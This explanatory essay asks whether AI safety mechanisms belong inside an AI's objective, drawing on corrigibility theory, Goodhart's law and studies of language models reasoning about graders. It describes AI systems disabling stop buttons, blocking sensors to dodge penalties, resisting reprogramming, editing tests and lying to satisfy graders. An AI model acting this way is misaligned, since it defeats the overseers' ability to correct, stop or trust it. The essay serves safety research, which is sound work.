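# Whether Safety Mechanisms Belong Inside the Objective an AI Optimises

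## What an objective, a score and a safety mechanism are

A safety mechanism is a component added to an AI system to limit or correct it, such as a stop button, a penalty for causing damage, a filter on outputs, or a second program that checks the first one's work. An objective is what the developer has set a training process or a planning agent to maximise. Developers can connect the two in several ways, and AI safety researchers disagree about which is best. A system may have no incentive to keep a mechanism that doesn't count towards its objective, but if the mechanism does count, the search for higher scores also favours whatever treatment of the mechanism raises the score.

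A robot that delivers parcels around an office building might have a stop button. Its developer could deduct points whenever the robot tampers with the button, or rank an intact button above any number of delivered parcels. The developer could also leave the button out of the score and protect it with a locked cover. The question for each design is whether the button will still stop the robot as the robot gets better at scoring.

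### Rewards, plans and aims

Much of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. The reward is a number the system receives for its behaviour. Its policy is the rule it uses to select actions. Barto's *Reinforcement Learning* defines a policy as a function that gives the probability of each possible action in every state. Training adjusts the policy to bring in more reward over time, usually counting later rewards for less than sooner ones. For a language model, the state is the text so far and an action is the next piece of text.

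Planning is another way to reach a high score. A planning agent uses a model to predict what each available action would lead to, and takes the action with the highest expected score. A chess program that looks ten moves ahead is planning, but a pigeon that pecks a lever because the lever has produced grain before may not be.

An evaluation function does the scoring for both planners and trained systems. For a planner, it determines what the agent pursues. For a trained system, it only shapes the system during training. Halberstadt (2021), in *The evaluation function of an AI is not its aim*, warns against confusing this function with the system's aim, which is what the system actually pursues after training. Halberstadt compares this to evolution, which selected our ancestors for reproduction but produced people who want sex even when they use birth control.

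A reward is nearly always a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the designer wants. Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking its target once someone optimises for it. According to *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), a system under enough optimisation pressure (how hard and how long a process searches for higher scores) tends to satisfy the reward signal instead of the true objective if the signal is learnable and easier to satisfy. The paper draws on experiments in which a language model judged self-improving agents. Six rounds of recalibrating the judge produced one gain, which came from fixing the order of its output. Four rounds of changes to the content of its grading instructions produced none.

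### The delivery robot in numbers

Suppose the delivery robot scores 10 for finishing a trip and 0 if it is stopped. The operator presses the stop button with probability 0.3. Before setting off, the robot can disable the button, which lowers its score by 1.

- Leave the button alone: 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7
- Disable the button: 10 − 1 = 9

A robot that only maximises expected reward disables the stop button, even if it has no wish to survive. A press has a 0.3 chance of happening and would lose the robot 10 in reward, so disabling the button avoids an expected loss of 3. This raises the expected reward as long as the act of disabling reduces it by less than 3. If disabling reduces the reward by 1, the robot gains whenever the chance of a press is above one in ten. The operator presses stop for a reason, perhaps because a child is in the corridor, but the reward doesn't take such reasons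 into account. The operator would have stopped three in ten of the deliveries that give the robot its expected reward of 9.

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) presents nearly the same situation as a small computer game. An agent earns a reward of 50 for crossing a warehouse grid and loses 1 for every step. Its path runs through a cell that, half the time, holds it for the rest of the episode. The agent can take a detour over a floor switch that turns this interruption off. The designers wanted an agent that neither seeks nor avoids interruption, and they measured this with a second score hidden from the agent.

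The researchers trained two learning algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps each. A2C learned to make the detour and use the switch, while Rainbow ignored the interruptions. This is because A2C learns from the results of its own behaviour, including interruptions. Rainbow estimates the value of each move separately, and the researchers had changed its code slightly so that an interruption counted against the move forced on the agent, not the move it had chosen. So a reward that favours disabling the button does not guarantee that a trained system will learn to disable it.

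Good behaviour also doesn't show which goal a system is pursuing. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, turned the same gridworlds into text and gave them to language models without explaining the goal or the reward. On the warehouse grid, one model, Qwen3-235B-Thinking, averaged 41 on the hidden score, which is about the maximum. Çağatan and Zhao inspected the runs and found that the model had mistaken the letter I, which marks the interruption cell, for an item to collect. It went straight into the cell and, once shut down, concluded that the item "must have been picked up".

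### Where the mechanism can sit

The simplest arrangement makes safety a weighted term in the reward. The delivery robot would lose points for touching the button, and training would push up the total. *AUDITPLAN* (2026), which concerns language models that have to refuse harmful requests, uses a standard version as its baseline. The baseline scales five components to between 0 and 1, multiplies each by a weight and adds them up. One component scores whether the model refuses or answers appropriately, and another penalises leaks of confidential text. This reward left two shortcuts open. A model could refuse broadly while mislabelling the threat, or it could write a plausible safety plan that had little to do with the answer it then gave. A safety mechanism used this way is absorbed, meaning its output affects the optimised score, so optimisation acts on the mechanism too.

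In a weighted sum, a large enough gain on one measure can offset a loss on another. A constraint is a limit that behaviour must satisfy regardless of gains elsewhere. *From Proposal to Verified Effect* (2026) argues for using constraints to choose between versions of a software agent, because under a weighted score a gain in speed could numerically offset an authorization failure. Praxa, the system it presents, therefore rejects any version that does worse on authorization or safety, however good its other results are.

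A lexicographic order has a similar effect. It ranks options by their highest-priority score and uses each lower score only to break ties on all the scores above it. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) orders five scores this way, placing safety scores such as deference to humans and access to the off switch above the task reward. If the delivery robot's first priority were an intact button, it would never compare 9 with 7.

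The developer can instead keep the button's effect in the reward and remove the agent's motive for resisting it. Stuart Armstrong's technique of utility indifference does this by giving the agent, on shutdown, the reward it would otherwise have expected. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) analyses the technique in a formal model. For the delivery robot, the expected reward is 10, so leaving the button alone is worth 10, while disabling it is still worth only 9.

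A designer can also build the operator's judgement into the goal itself. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) models a robot that is uncertain how much a human values the outcome and treats the human's decision whether to press the off switch as evidence. This robot has a reason to keep the switch working, because a press gives it useful information. A robot that assumes its reward is correct has an incentive to disable the switch, except when the human is perfectly rational.

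Finally, the mechanism can stay outside the score as a monitor, which is a person or system that checks the AI for misbehaviour. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, by Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, describes using one language model to read another's written reasoning. Whether a monitor stays outside the score depends on how developers use it as much as on how they design it. If they train several versions of the AI and keep the one the monitor flags least, they are using the monitor's verdicts as a score.

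### How an absorbed mechanism weakens

One way this can happen is through planning. The delivery robot's model of the world includes the button, the operator and the 0.3, so the robot can calculate that it gains from disabling the button. Adding a penalty does not stop this calculation. Soares and colleagues considered an agent that loses utility for deceiving its programmers, and argued that the penalty only gives it a reason to look for ways of influencing the programmers' beliefs that fall outside the definition of deception.

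The other route, selection, needs no such insight. Suppose a developer trains many delivery robots, and a few happen to take corners so tightly that they knock the stop button loose. They lose 1 point a trip for the knocks but still average 9, while the others average 7. Training reinforces whatever the high scorers did, so after enough rounds the whole fleet corners that way, even if no robot has any representation of what the button is for. A2C learned its detour in the warehouse grid by this kind of trial and error.

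Selection can act on more than a network's weights. According to *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026), it can also happen when someone picks among a model's outputs by score or keeps revising the stored text that steers the model. *Harmony Harness* (2026) describes an automated search over harnesses, the software that surrounds a language model and organises its work. One variant got a perfect safety score on the tests that guided the search, but the score was an artefact. In a milder form of the same failure, variants hard-coded features of those tests. They were right often enough on the tests for the search to accept them, but they could not carry over to new cases. *Harmony Harness* therefore keeps security as a separate objective and judges it on tests that the search does not optimise against.

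Çağatan and Zhao found something comparable when they trained language models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters directly on the visible reward of the gridworlds. The gap between the visible and the hidden score widened. Their explanation, which doesn't involve any intention to evade, is that the models were competent enough at the start to settle on whatever earned reward locally before they had come across the safer behaviour.

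Developers should look for different signs depending on the route. A planner can find a way round the button that nobody has tried, but its reasoning may contain traces of the plan that a monitor could catch. Selection can only strengthen behaviour that has already occurred in some form, though it can do this without any plan for a monitor to detect.

### Five criteria for corrigibility

An agent is corrigible if the people in charge can correct, modify or shut it down without it resisting or manipulating them. Soares and colleagues turned part of this idea into criteria for a utility function, using a stop button as the test case. A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, and the agent maximises the expected value of that number.

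1. The function must give the agent an incentive to shut down when someone presses the button.
2. It must give the agent no incentive to prevent a press.
3. It must give the agent no incentive to press the button itself or to bring a press about in some other way.
4. It must favour building sub-agents and successors only in so far as those also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise, the agent should maximise its ordinary task function.

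The delivery robot, as first described, fails the criterion against preventing a button press. If the developer gave it a score of 20 for being stopped, it would fail the criterion against causing a press, because it would score highest by getting itself stopped on every trip. Soares and colleagues knew of no function that met all five criteria. They saw a particular tension between creating obedient successors and doing the ordinary task, since keeping up the shutdown behaviour takes time and effort that the task function does not reward.

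### A mechanism without a defender

The same tension lies behind the main objection to keeping safety out of the objective. Soares and colleagues' informal account of corrigibility includes a tendency to repair safety measures that break, or at least to notify the programmers. An agent whose objective ignores the stop button has no reason to do either. Suppose the delivery robot rewrites its driving software, and the lines that check for the stop signal slow it down slightly. The robot isn't opposed to those lines, but its objective gives it no reason to copy them into the new version. Their co-author Yudkowsky argues in *The AI must tolerate your safety measures* that an AI indifferent to a safety measure in its code would tend to leave that code out when it next modifies itself.

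*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) describes the reverse effect. Its agent's reward function encodes shutdown behaviour, which gives the agent an incentive to protect that function, including the shutdown part. One of the conditions for this result is that the ordinary task reward contains no explicit incentive related to the shutdown button. Yudkowsky is wary of giving an AI too much motivation to keep its off switch, because it might substitute its own ideas of what an off switch should do. In most cases he would settle for an AI that leaves its safety measures alone. He makes an exception for measures in code that the AI can rewrite, where some positive motivation is necessary.

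The seriousness of the objection depends on what the agent can alter. Praxa's optimiser may revise an agent's role instructions and the flow of information, but it cannot edit credentials, policies or the procedure that judges its proposals. Whoever holds those permissions is the defender in that system. *From Proposal to Verified Effect* does not yet show that this arrangement withstands a determined search by the optimiser, because its comparison evaluated a candidate that the optimiser had not produced. A delivery robot that cannot change its own software poses little danger of this kind, but one that writes the software for the next model of robot poses more, even if it has never interfered with its own button.

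## Whether an AI aims at the score it is trained on

The delivery robot that compares 9 with 7 maximises its expected reward because its designer built it that way, but training an AI on a reward does not guarantee that it will maximise that reward. Discussions of AI risk often confuse three ways an evaluation function can relate to an AI. The function may have shaped the AI, because training kept behaviour that scored well. The AI may pursue the function's output, in which case it would choose a higher score over finished work if it could have only one. Or the AI may use the function to judge plans, much as a chess program scores the positions its moves could lead to.

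A robot given ten points per trip could have any of these relations to its score, and on an ordinary day it would deliver parcels in every case. The robots would behave differently when the score stopped matching the parcels delivered, which is also when a safety mechanism has to work.

### The argument from evolution

Halberstadt arrived at the distinction by thinking about GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI trained to predict how a text continues. A superhuman version might in principle make its predictions perfect by hacking the internet and making every page identical. Halberstadt thinks this is unlikely because a clumsy hack would not improve the predictions at all, so training would have no series of small successes to build on. Training might give the model the knowledge to carry out the hack, since it has to be able to continue an essay about hacking, but would not give it a motive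 to do so. The comparison with evolution rests on the same point, since natural selection also keeps only traits that have already helped organisms reproduce.

Halberstadt considers it good news that a trained system may have no goals, since that would weaken the argument that almost any goal leads a capable agent to seek power. The bad news is that the system may instead have goals of its own that merely happened to score well. Even a developer whose evaluation function captured exactly what humanity wants would not get a system with that goal.

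A commenter on the post, JBlack, accepted the distinction but disagreed that it was good news. JBlack argued that whatever goals a powerful system ends up with could still lead it to seek power, and that its developers would find those goals harder to see. Halberstadt answered that human inner goals are fairly weak, since most people would not take over the world to get more sex. JBlack replied that some people do try to take over the world, and that they fail because human ability varies so little, not because they lack the will. JBlack's argument is stronger, because a single species with a narrow range of ability is little evidence of how strongly a machine would pursue its goals.

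Another commenter, Harmless, objected that once training ends, a model like GPT-3 is just a fixed procedure that turns a short text into probabilities for what comes next, not an optimiser. That was a fair description in 2021, but it fits less well now that language models work through long tasks as agents.

A third commenter, Carl Shulman, pointed out that recent experiments had already produced systems with the wrong aim. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) recalls a game-playing agent whose designers rewarded it for collecting a coin. The coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run to the right.

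### What reward does during training

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Alex Turner argues in more detail that reinforcement learning does not, in general, produce reward optimisers. He defines a reward optimiser as an agent that would reliably choose reward over the finished task if it could have only one.

His example is a robot that a person trains by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the computations that were active just before it, such as recognising rubbish and reaching for it. If the robot later works out that the button causes these changes, it could seize the button, but its decisions still come from habits that concern rubbish, and pressing the button serves none of them. It may even foresee that pressing the button would train it to do only that and leave the rubbish on the floor.

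Turner argues that training for high reward selects just as strongly for pursuing anything that reliably goes with reward as for pursuing reward itself. If an agent earns reward only at a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training favours seeking reward, reaching the goal and approaching red things equally. Some learning algorithms provably converge on the policy with the most reward, but the proofs assume that the agent tries everything, and a real robot that did so would soon destroy itself.

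Turner later specified that the argument concerns model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust behaviour directly in response to reward and do not plan with a model of the world. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, an online question about the essay, cites the writer gwern for the opposing view that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. Gwern regards model-free learning as a fallback for when nothing smarter is available, and points to systems such as AlphaZero, a game-playing program that searches through future moves. This seriously limits Turner's conclusion, because the more a system decides by searching for high scores as it runs, the less its training history protects it from aiming at the score.

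Turner has acknowledged that language models create another difficulty for his argument. He had argued that a system early in training has learned nothing about reward, so it can have no thoughts about reward for training to strengthen. A language model, however, learns about reinforcement learning from text before its own reinforcement learning begins. Turner now considers reward optimisation more likely than he did in 2022, though he still predicts that ordinary training will not produce it spontaneously. He also distinguishes it from the cheating that developers commonly see, such as writing a test's expected answers into the code. A model that does this satisfies the specification in an unintended way, but it need not be aiming at the score. When an Anthropic experiment let Claude rewrite its own reward function, Claude did so in far fewer than 1% of trials.

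### When an agent hunts for high ratings

Turner's other argument from 2022 concerns agents that do aim at an evaluation. Many designs for safe AI pair an actor, which proposes plans, with a grader, which rates them. Suppose a developer wants diamonds and builds an actor that only wants to find the plan the grader rates highest for diamonds. If some bizarre plan would confuse the grader into giving it an enormous rating, the actor prefers that plan to any plan for a real diamond mine, and it can get that rating without touching the grader's hardware. Even if the rating were the one Albert Einstein would hypothetically give after long thought, the actor would still look for a plan that Einstein would overrate.

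An actor that considers many plans and picks the one with the highest estimated value tends to pick one that is overestimated, even if it has no talent for deception. Statisticians and decision theorists call this the optimiser's curse. Suppose that every plan is worth 0 and that the grader's rating adds a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The best-rated of 10 plans will then have an average rating of about 1.5, all of it error. With 1,000 plans, the average is about 3.2. Deliberate search makes the problem worse because it leads directly to the kinds of plan where the errors are largest.

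An agent can use ratings to choose between plans without aiming for the highest possible rating. A person who thinks of three ways to spend an afternoon and picks the most appealing is not searching for whatever plan would feel most appealing. Turner describes two schoolchildren, one who wants to work hard and one who wants his mother to judge that he works hard. They behave alike as long as the mother is cleverer than they are. Then the second child notices that his mother has a crush on the gym teacher and, without realising it, she thinks better of plans that involve the gym. He starts spending time there, while the first child, who wants to work hard, has no reason to exploit her bias.

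The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah gave what is probably the strongest reply. Shah argues that the danger comes from strong selection for a slightly wrong target, which Turner's alternative does not remove. An agent that compares only three plans can't be assumed safer without an explanation of where those plans came from, because a capable agent does not produce them at random. A fair comparison also has to weigh the risk that a grader-driven agent fools its grader against the risk that an agent with instilled values has the wrong ones. An agent with the wrong values can't be relied on to avoid misleading inputs, since it would use those same values to decide what counts as misleading. Shah's reply weakens the claim that instilling values is clearly the better approach, but it does not refute the warning that a grader has to withstand whatever an agent searching for high ratings can find.

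### Reading the counter or judging the outcome

In *Learning What to Value* (2011), Daniel Dewey distinguished planning agents that maximise the rewards they will receive from those that apply a utility function directly to the futures they predict. Tom Everitt and colleagues developed the idea in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2021), where the agent scores predicted futures with its present reward function, even if that function would have changed by then.

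Suppose the delivery robot has time for five trips a day, and an electronic counter adds 10 for each parcel. The robot can use the time for one trip to overwrite the counter so that it shows 1,000 whatever happens afterwards.

| Plan for the day | Final counter reading | Parcels delivered | Value at 10 per parcel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make five deliveries | 50 | 5 | 50 |
| Overwrite the counter, then make four deliveries | 1,000 | 4 | 40 |
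| Overwrite the counter, then stand idle | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |

A robot that maximises its counter's future reading overwrites the counter, since 1,000 is higher than 50. It then has no reason to work rather than stand idle. A robot that judges outcomes by its present function can also predict that overwriting would produce a reading of 1,000, but its function counts parcels and ignores the display, so it makes five deliveries.

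This leaves some problems unsolved. A robot that counts parcels still gains by disabling its stop button, because it can deliver more parcels if nobody can stop it. If its function takes a camera image as evidence of delivery, the robot could also raise its count by holding a photograph of a parcel in front of the camera. Everitt and colleagues treat this kind of tampering with the inputs as a separate problem from tampering with the function.

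The robot may also resist correction. Suppose the operator plans to reprogram it tonight to collect empty bottles. Its current function would score tomorrow at 0 instead of 50, so the robot gains by blocking the change even if it misses a delivery worth 10 to do so. Everitt and colleagues describe a variant that avoids this. It plans as though its current function will go on choosing its actions, so it never counts the reprogramming as a loss. It also has no incentive to stop anyone else from changing the function.

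### Do language models pursue their grader?

Ordinary behaviour can't show whether a trained language model aims at its score. When the grader rewards what the developer intends, a model that aims for a high score acts the same as one that aims to do what the developer intends. Researchers have therefore studied what models write while reasoning, and how they act when the grader rewards something the developer didn't intend.

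In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, a report on OpenAI's alignment blog, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) tracked the model o3 through part of its reinforcement learning, before any safety training. Metagaming, their term for reasoning about rewards, grading or oversight that the task does not mention, became more common in tests of both alignment and ability. On alignment tests, explicit remarks that the scenario looked like such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although this stage of training had included no alignment tests. Longer reasoning does not explain the increase, because metagaming also rose steadily on a task where the reasoning stayed about the same length.

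Later alignment training reduced metagaming unevenly. On a task that tempts the model to claim it has solved an impossible coding problem, metagaming fell only slightly, from 62.1% to 58.3%. On a task about falsifying records, it fell from 54.9% to 2.7%, and the rate of misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya could not yet tell whether the model had learned to act well for better reasons or had stopped writing down the old ones. They confirmed metagaming in only about 0.03% of the ChatGPT responses they sampled from actual use.

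*A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes a test in which the user asks for an odd or an even number, and a field in the prompt hints that the other kind earns the reward. The late version of o3 followed the hint more often than the early version or the released model did. It followed the hint when the field had a name like "score" or "grade" but not when it was called "cost" or "loss", so it was not simply obeying any instruction in the prompt. It still sometimes followed the hint after a warning that people would read its reasoning if it disobeyed the user, in some cases because it had concluded that the warning was a bluff.

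Commenters disagreed about what this shows. One thought that a model with long-term plans of its own would not give itself away for so little gain, and took the result as a sign that the model was simply seeking reward. Another replied that the reasoning was too convoluted to show the model's goal, and that a scheming model might correctly expect no serious consequences from failing such a trivial test.

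Højmark and colleagues designed an experiment to test whether a model follows its grader's preferences or its users'. They trained two copies of a model, each on a different set of thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. In one set, the grader prefers a compact way of writing Python lists and users prefer explicit loops. In the other set, the preferences are reversed. The documents describe what each party likes but not how an AI behaves. If the two copies then write different code, the difference shows whose preference the model follows. An earlier version of the method gave the model one party's preference at a time and failed, because models took that party's preference as a clue to everyone else's.

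To check the method on models with known aims, Højmark and colleagues trained one model to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The method identified the right party every time on short programming problems. On three other sets of tasks, it wrongly showed the user-pleasing model leaning slightly towards the grader. They blame weak training of that model, and add that the original model already leaned towards the grader.

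They then applied the method to four stages of o3's reinforcement learning, again without safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, o3 became more likely as training went on to follow the grader's preferences when they conflicted with those of users or OpenAI's leadership, or with a fictional European law. Its choices in conflicts that did not involve the grader changed comparatively little, so it had not simply become more responsive to authority.

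The most striking test set honesty against completing the task. The model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, then finds it needs the tool to finish the job. One copy of the model had learned from the documents that the grader wants the task completed while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other had learned the reverse.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader wanted completion | Broke the promise when the grader wanted honesty |
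|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The belief about the grader roughly doubled the odds of a broken promise in the early version and multiplied them by nearly 70 in the late one. When the late version believed that the grader rewarded completion, it broke its promise 87% of the time, which was close to its rate before it had seen any documents. It was therefore already lying before it acquired that belief, and it mostly stopped when it believed that honesty would score well.

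The same method distinguished models that had learned to cheat from the originals. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained two models on programming problems until they passed by editing the files that tested their work. The one based on OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b shifted towards the grader's preferred style by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original. The one based on Kimi K2.5 shifted by 15 points, compared with 2 for the original.

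These results count against the strongest reading of Halberstadt and Turner, that training leaves behind only habits that were once rewarded, because a fixed habit would not reverse when the model's beliefs about the grader do. But the results do not show a reward optimiser in Turner's sense. In the promise test, pleasing the grader and finishing the task were the same act, and the late model made no attempt to change the reward signal. The evidence on o3 also comes from a single training run and mostly from short tasks. And the method can't distinguish a model that values approval for its own sake from one that seeks approval for some further purpose.

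Evidence from inside other models is consistent with this. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reports significant rates of reasoning about being graded, some of which never appears in the model's written reasoning. This awareness grew during training and was lower in deployment. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the internal signals associated with it, the model earned less reward in training, but the main change was in style and presentation, with no great rise in misbehaviour. Grader awareness therefore affected the model's behaviour, though mostly in minor ways.

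How flexibly models pursue reward remains disputed. *Models may behave differently in graded episodes*, an online essay, distinguishes reflexes instilled by reward from flexible pursuit of reward. It attributes much of the everyday misbehaviour of coding models to reflex, because the misbehaviour continues after the user has made clear that it pleases nobody. One of the researchers behind the metagaming report objected that models do adapt to what they think the grader wants. The essay's author agreed and said that the pattern depends on the context. The same model may work out what a grader wants in a coding test and fall back on habit in a conversation.

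### Consequences for planning and selection

If the score has shaped an AI but is not what the AI aims at, the main danger is that training selects for unsafe habits. The robots that knocked their buttons loose by cornering tightly would keep doing so after the developer switched the score off. Wider testing can expose such a habit, and further training can replace it. But including the button in the score does not make the AI value the button, so the AI may be no more inclined to protect a safety mechanism that is in the reward than one that is left out.

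An AI that pursues the score may plan how to handle the button to get more points, even if nobody set out to build a planner. It will respect the button as long as it believes that points depend on doing so, just as the late version of o3 kept its promise when it thought the grader was rewarding honesty. More varied training is a weak remedy. Højmark and colleagues point out that a model that correctly guesses what the grader rewards also scores well in the new situations, so training has nothing to correct. Training on a monitor's verdict gives the model another grader to anticipate.

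The behaviour of an agent that judges plans with a built-in function depends heavily on how widely it searches and whether it seeks good outcomes or high ratings. If it seeks high ratings, it has a reason to look for any flaw in a safety term. An agent that judges outcomes by its present function will not tamper with the counter that records its score, but it will still work around a shutdown button that the function omits.

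An AI's relation to the score can also change during training. Reinforcement learning strengthened whatever scored well in o3, and the model's attention to the grader grew. A developer who finds only harmless habits in an early version can't assume that the finished model will have nothing more.

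## Safety as a penalty inside the reward

If the reward includes a penalty for interfering with a safety mechanism, an AI will still interfere when doing so gains it more reward than the penalty takes away.

### The price of disabling the button

The delivery robot expects a reward of 7 if it leaves its stop button alone and 9 if it disables it. Suppose the developer adds a penalty p for disabling the button, and a sensor detects this with probability q. The expected reward for disabling the button is then 9 − qp. The robot leaves the button alone only if that is less than 7, so qp has to exceed 2.

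The size of the penalty matters even with a perfect sensor. When q = 1, a penalty of 3 deters the robot but a penalty of 1 does not. The threshold also depends on the rest of the reward. If the reward for a finished trip is 1,000 instead of 10, leaving the button alone is worth 700 and disabling it is worth 999, so qp must exceed 299. A developer who raises the reward for urgent deliveries but forgets to raise the penalty makes disabling the button worthwhile again.

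The threshold also rises with the chance that the operator presses the button. With an expected penalty of 2.5, the robot complies when the operator stops three trips in ten, because disabling the button gains it only 2 before the penalty. If the corridors fill up and the operator starts stopping four trips in ten, the gain rises to 3 and the robot disables the button just when the operator needs it more.

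The robot may also be able to change q. Let p = 5 and q = 0.5, and suppose the robot can block the sensor's view, which subtracts 0.5 from its reward but cuts q to 0.1.

- Leave the button alone: 7
- Disable it in view of the sensor: 9 − 0.5 × 5 = 6.5
- Block the sensor, then disable the button: 9 − 0.5 − 0.1 × 5 = 8

The robot complies if it can't block the sensor. If it can, it blocks the sensor and disables the button. Without the penalty, it would have had no reason to block the sensor, since doing so would only have lowered its reward by 0.5.

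A penalty above 15 would deter even the hidden act, but large penalties make false alarms more harmful. If the sensor wrongly reports tampering on one honest trip in a hundred, a penalty of 1,000 reduces an honest robot's reward by an average of 10 per trip. That is more than the 7 it earns, so it would do better to stay in the depot.

### Choosing the weight

A developer often has a specific limit in mind, such as no more than one collision a year. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, point out that a penalty weight cannot express such a limit. The weight sets how much task performance the system will give up for safety, which only indirectly determines how safe the system becomes. Finding a weight that meets the limit usually takes trial and error, with a full training run for each trial. In one of their examples, where at least half of a network's parameters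 had to be zero, the search took seven runs.

In another experiment, a classifier had to give one of two classes an average probability of at least 70%. Ramirez and colleagues tried 20 penalty weights spread over six orders of magnitude. The 14 smallest left the average at 54% or lower, and the six largest raised it to 75% or more. Among the weights that met the requirement, the one that came closest to 70% gave 74% accuracy, although 84% was achievable at exactly 70%. They acknowledge that a finer search might have found a weight that worked.

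Sometimes there is no such weight. Suppose a system chooses a setting x from 0 to π/2, with a task loss of cos x and a danger of sin x. The developer will accept a danger of at most 0.5. The best permitted setting is x = π/6, where the danger is exactly 0.5 and the loss is about 0.87. With a penalty of weight c, the system minimises cos x + c sin x instead, and no value of c makes it choose a setting between the two extremes. For any c below 1, it chooses π/2, where the loss is 0 and the danger is 1. For any c above 1, it chooses 0, where the danger is 0 and the loss is 1.

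Under mild conditions, the right penalty weight always exists in convex problems, roughly those in which a mixture of two solutions is never worse than the average of the two. The developer still has to find that weight. Training a neural network is rarely a convex problem. Some methods avoid searching for the weight by adjusting it automatically during training until the safety limit holds.

Ramirez and colleagues also object that penalties make it hard to hold anyone to account. Lowering a penalty weight relaxes a safety requirement, but it looks like routine tuning. A language model that was supposed to give no unsafe answers may then give a few in exchange for being slightly more helpful, even though nobody stated that trade-off.

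### Four ways a measure of safety can mislead

In these examples the penalty at least applied to the right thing, but most penalties apply to something easier to measure than harm. In 2018, David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished four ways optimisation can break the link between a measure and its goal. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) briefly defines all four.

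Regressional Goodhart comes from differences between a measure and its goal, such as random error. The optimiser's curse is an example. Suppose a developer tests 50 versions of a chatbot on a small set of dangerous requests and keeps the one with the fewest harmful answers. If half of the variation in the scores is noise, a version that beats the average by 10 points is probably only about 5 points better. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes this as apparently the easiest kind of Goodhart to beat, because a developer can discount high scores to allow for noise.

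In extremal Goodhart, the measure tracks the goal only within the ordinary range. Robots that drive slowly hit fewer people, so a developer penalises speed. If the penalty is heavy enough, the robot stops in the corridor and blocks a fire exit. This kind of failure is harder to anticipate because it doesn't show up in data from ordinary speeds.

Causal Goodhart occurs when a measure correlates with the goal but does not cause it. A chatbot that handles medical questions carefully may often add warnings to its answers. If the developer penalises answers that have no warning, the chatbot can add warnings without handling the questions any more carefully. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a similar example. Longer answers may tend to be better because informative answers are longer, but selecting for length does not make answers more informative.

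A system that manipulates the measure, as the robot does when it blocks the sensor, is an example of adversarial Goodhart. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* did not expect its experiments to capture this, because the models of 2022 were not capable enough, and it warns that its results may break down for more capable models. That warning matters more now that models such as o3 reason about what their graders will reward. More testing reduces random error but helps little against a system that can tell when it is being tested.

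The damage from optimising a measure too hard depends partly on how large its rare errors are. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form of the law, in which further optimisation stops helping the goal, from a strong form, in which it harms the goal. They prove that the tail of the error's distribution determines which form applies. Suppose the true safety of different designs varies as people's heights do, while the errors in measuring it vary as incomes do, with a few enormous values. A design with an extraordinary safety score then almost certainly got it from an enormous error.

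Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue persuasively in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that developers cannot locate the breaking point in advance, because they would need a mathematical description of what they really want. They also call the strong form a plausible default for general-purpose AI, since errors can grow in any of the many respects that the objective leaves out. This second claim is less certain. The theorems they rely on cover particular families of distributions, and not knowing the size of the rare errors is no evidence that they are large.

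### Why real value can rise and then fall

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains geometrically why training on a proxy can first help and then harm. Any policy can be described by how often it performs each action in each state, with later occasions counting for less. The policy's expected total reward is the sum of these frequencies, each multiplied by the reward for that action in that state.

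Each policy's list of frequencies defines a point in space. The points for all possible policies fill a convex polytope, a shape with flat sides and corners. A reward function corresponds to a direction across this shape, and the reward rises steadily as the policy moves in that direction. The angle between the proxy's direction and the true reward's direction measures how much the two differ. If the angle is zero, they rank all policies in the same order.

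A hypothetical robot has three hours a day, which it can spend standing idle, delivering parcels or checking that fire doors are clear. An hour of deliveries is worth 1 and an hour of checks is worth 2, but the developer's reward mistakenly gives 2 for deliveries and 1 for checks. (Replacing the reward for checks with a penalty of 1 for every hour not spent on them would have the same effect, because it would lower every daily total by 3.) Before training, the robot acts at random and spends an hour on each activity.

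| Stage of training | Hours idle | Hours of deliveries | Hours of checks | Reward | Real value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| No idle time left | 0 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| Highest reward | 0 | 3 | 0 | 6 | 3 |

At first, the robot can raise the reward fastest by turning idle time into deliveries, which also raises the real value. When no idle time is left, the robot has reached one of the shape's sides. It can then raise the reward further only by replacing checks with deliveries, so the reward keeps rising while the real value falls.

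Larger problems work the same way. If the angle between the two rewards is less than 90 degrees, the true reward rises as long as the path runs through the interior of the shape. When the path reaches a side, it has to turn and follow that side, and the true reward may fall along the new direction. There are usually many such turns, and a fall may start at any of them.

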